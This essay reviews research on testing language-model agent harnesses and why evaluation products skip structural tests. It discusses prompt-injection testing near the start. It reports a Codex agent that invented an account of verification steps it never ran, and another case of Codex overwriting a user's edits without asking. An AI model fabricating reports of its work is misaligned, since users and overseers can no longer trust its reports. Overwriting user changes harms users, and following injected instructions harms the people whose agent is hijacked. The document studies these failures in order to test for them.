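The clearest gap is in testing for prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. Dai and colleagues identified 45 projects in which such content could influence a sensitive action, and nearly all lacked a test for it. They recommend tests that fail when someone removes a protection, such as a required approval. A scripted model is well suited to these tests because it can request the forbidden action every time. Chawla and Koul tested guarded tools in much the same way.

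*Tangent* (Pan, Stennett and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers test agent applications. Xiong and colleagues, who measured how thorough such tests are, contrast their study with *Tangent* and Hasan and colleagues' work, which they say mainly describe the kinds of test developers write. *Testing the Untestable?* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 99 reports by university students who had built applications on language models. The students combined unit tests with exploratory testing and repeated changes to their prompts. Students may not work like professional teams, but their mix of methods is similar.

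Developers already write many structural tests with pytest, mocking libraries and the stand-ins in their frameworks, so a survey of evaluation products misses most of this work. In the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues measured, the developers' tests reached, on average, less than half of the LLM-dependent code.

### A hosted service sees the run too late

The survey by Kohl and colleagues doesn't explain why evaluation products leave out structural testing, and the vendors' documentation doesn't appear to either. Any account of the vendors' motives is therefore an inference, although some of the facts behind it are documented.

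Amazon's AgentCore, a hosted service, receives an agent's spans after the run, often minutes later. By then the model has already replied, so the service can't substitute another response. That would require code inside the customer's program, which AWS Labs publishes in a separate library, the Generative AI Toolkit. We would expect this division if the service's position outside the program limited its features.

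The same limit applies to code coverage.

But this reason doesn't explain the other products. DeepEval and Promptfoo run on the developer's own computer, where they could easily supply a scripted model. LangSmith is a hosted platform, yet its pytest plugin replays recorded model responses inside the developer's process. The limit on hosted services is real, but they can overcome it with fairly little work by publishing a small library.

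### Pytest already exists

Vendors have little reason to rebuild free tools that developers already use. Hasan and colleagues, among others, have documented that use. In its older guide to Opik, Comet left conventional and mocked tests to pytest, which is close to direct evidence of the motive.

This is a convincing explanation for the lack of coverage reports. A vendor's version of coverage.py would add little unless it separated out the LLM-dependent code.

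This argument is less convincing for scripted models. Pytest can replace a function, but it doesn't define what a valid model response looks like or match tool results to the requests they answer. Frameworks such as Pydantic AI fill part of this gap. A team with its own harness has to build the scripted model itself, and many do it badly. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, test generation worked far better when the generator had help following each harness's rules, and an evaluation company could sell that help.

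### Every harness is different

Agent frameworks differ in how they store messages, register tools and pass work between agents, and these designs keep changing. Kohl and colleagues' toolkit, for example, is tied to Amazon Bedrock. To support structural tests for every framework, a vendor would have to maintain many adapters. The influence of these differences on vendors is an inference, though the differences themselves are documented.

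The problem is much smaller at the network level. There are far fewer model providers than harnesses, so a local server that imitates one provider works with any harness that calls that provider. Kimi Code's developers test their agent with such servers. Differences in harness design better explain the lack of packaged tests for memory or planning, which each framework handles in its own way.

Different agent frameworks also have similar bugs. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, classified 409 fixed bugs in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents by symptom, cause and location. They scored how similar the frameworks' bug distributions were, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical), and the scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.88.

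Broad categories can make different bugs look alike, so Zhang and colleagues also took a sample of 35 bugs and searched for reports of each one in the other frameworks. Where they found none, they rewrote the code that triggered the bug and ran it in that framework. They conclude that the conditions that trigger bugs carry over between frameworks. A vendor could therefore offer one set of difficult test scenarios, with a small adapter for each framework.

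The code that connects a framework to its models would be a good place to start adding tests. Zhang and colleagues found 25% of the bugs there, more than in any other layer, but developers included a test with only 47% of the fixes.

### Buyers may want something else

Vendors may build what customers ask for, and customers may care most about whether the answers are good. This is the least supported of the five reasons, because both the demand and its effect are inferred. The products are consistent with it, since most of AgentCore's built-in evaluators score replies, and Comet's documentation has replaced pytest tests with rules in plain English. But this only shows what the companies sell, and they may have misjudged their customers.

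*Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence of what developers want. It classifies 809 feature requests for five agent frameworks. The main themes were more flexible ways to direct agents' work, easier development and delivery, support for more models, and more tools. Better testing isn't a theme of its own, though it could fall under development and delivery. The people who request features from a free framework may also not be the ones who choose an evaluation product.

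A simpler version of this argument doesn't depend on what buyers say. Teams can't use pytest to judge whether a new model writes better answers than the old one, but they can at least try with an evaluation product, so that is the more obvious thing to sell.

### Correct behaviour is hard to specify

An exact test needs an expected result, which is often unclear for agents. Zhu and colleagues also examined 5,669 bug reports and classified 76% of them as incorrect functionality, meaning the software did the wrong thing, usually without crashing. The percentage depends heavily on the categories and the frameworks. An earlier study described by Zhang and colleagues put only 31% of bugs in a category with the same name.

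The study by Chen and colleagues is more specific. Of its 255 response-dependent bugs, 108 were silent, with nothing to warn the user.

In Codex issue 6562, the agent made up an account of how it had verified some work. It said it had started the project with `pnpm dev`, opened the browser's developer tools, cleared the network log and examined the data in a request. The user had never given it access to the necessary tools, and the harness had no record of any such calls.

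A developer could try to catch this in three ways:

1. **Grade the reply.** A judge that sees only the reply would probably pass it, because it is detailed and consistent.
2. **Check the trace of a live run.** Code could look for a tool call containing `pnpm dev` and fail the test when it finds none. This works only if the developer guesses which steps the agent will invent. On the next run, it might claim to have run the unit tests. A more general check would need a language model to list the claims in the reply, after which code could compare them with the recorded calls.
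3. **Script the response.** A stand-in could return the false report without requesting any tools, so the problem would occur every time. But the developer still has to decide what the harness should do. It could display the report as usual, add a note that no tools ran, or send the report back to the model with a question. Until someone chooses, there is nothing to assert.

The third approach shows why a scripted model doesn't solve this problem by itself. Scripting makes the model's behaviour repeatable, but the test also needs a requirement that the harness must meet. Chen and colleagues, citing Kohl and colleagues, recommend scripting the triggering response. They also call for new checks that compare an agent's claims with its trace.

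In 54 of the 108 silent cases, the model did not follow an instruction, and in another 18 it made something up. In many of these 72 cases, the harness may have worked as its developers intended. The other 36 often involve clearer requirements. For example, Codex lost the record of its earlier edits when it shortened a conversation, and it clearly should have kept that record.

The remaining 147 bugs produced crashes, error messages, endless retries or hangs, and the correct behavior in these cases is much easier to specify. For instance, the harness shouldn't run a tool if the model leaves out a required argument. Unclear requirements are therefore a serious obstacle for perhaps 72 of the 255 bugs (28%). They help explain why products rely on LLM judges, which can apply a loosely worded standard, but they don't justify leaving out tests for the other bugs.

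### Will better models make the tests obsolete?

Some developers would rather wait for a better model than add more code to the harness. In 39 of the 255 cases, the project's developers said the problem lay with the model. In one case, Codex overwrote a user's changes to a file without asking. The user suggested that the harness record each file's version and check it before applying an edit. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". If the developer is right, tests of an elaborate safeguard would soon be useless, and they might discourage the team from deleting the safeguard.

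Some parts of agents become obsolete. One of LangChain's agents required the model to mark its reply with labels such as `Action:`, and crashed when a small model answered in ordinary sentences. The bug report received 81 comments, more than any other in the study. Many agents now receive tool requests as structured data, so testing how they parse such labels would have little value.

Developers sometimes restructure whole harnesses too. Of the ten agents that Xiong and colleagues studied, OpenHands had recently been split into several components, and Roo Code's developers archived its repository for restructuring during the study. Tests written for the old classes may need rewriting after such changes. Hasan and colleagues warn that what developers test now may soon be obsolete.

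But a better model doesn't repair a fault in the harness. In 23 of the bugs that Chen and colleagues studied, the model did something valid and the harness mishandled it. In Codex issue 4337, the model ran an ordinary command that took too long. The harness stopped the command, but a process the command had started kept running and held the output channel open. The harness waited for the channel to close, so the agent appeared to be working indefinitely. In a Gemini-CLI bug, the model wrote a valid commit message containing backticks. The harness passed it to the command line, which treated the text between the backticks as a command and removed it from the message.

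Better models also make some faults harder to find in live runs. Suppose a new model sends malformed arguments once in 100,000 tool calls, where the old one did so once in 1,000. A test run of 400 calls would have a 0.4% chance of reaching the code that handles malformed arguments, but a service that makes a million calls a day would still reach it about ten times a day. Scripting a model's response therefore becomes more useful as that response becomes rarer.

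Harnesses are also unlikely to disappear soon. Xiong and colleagues cite research in which changing only the harness substantially improved an agent's performance, which gives developers a reason to keep working on them. Further changes create more chances to introduce a fault, but also more tests to update.

The objection is therefore strongest against tests that depend on internal details, such as the exact order of messages or the name of a private function. A test that checks the phone number in the database, or confirms that one customer can't read another's data, should remain useful after a redesign, even if the developer has to rewrite its set-up. Language models can now do some of that rewriting with little effort, though someone still has to confirm that the new test checks the right thing. A team that expects to replace its harness within a few months can reasonably skip tests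 of the harness's internal details, but it will want tests of results and permissions during the switch.
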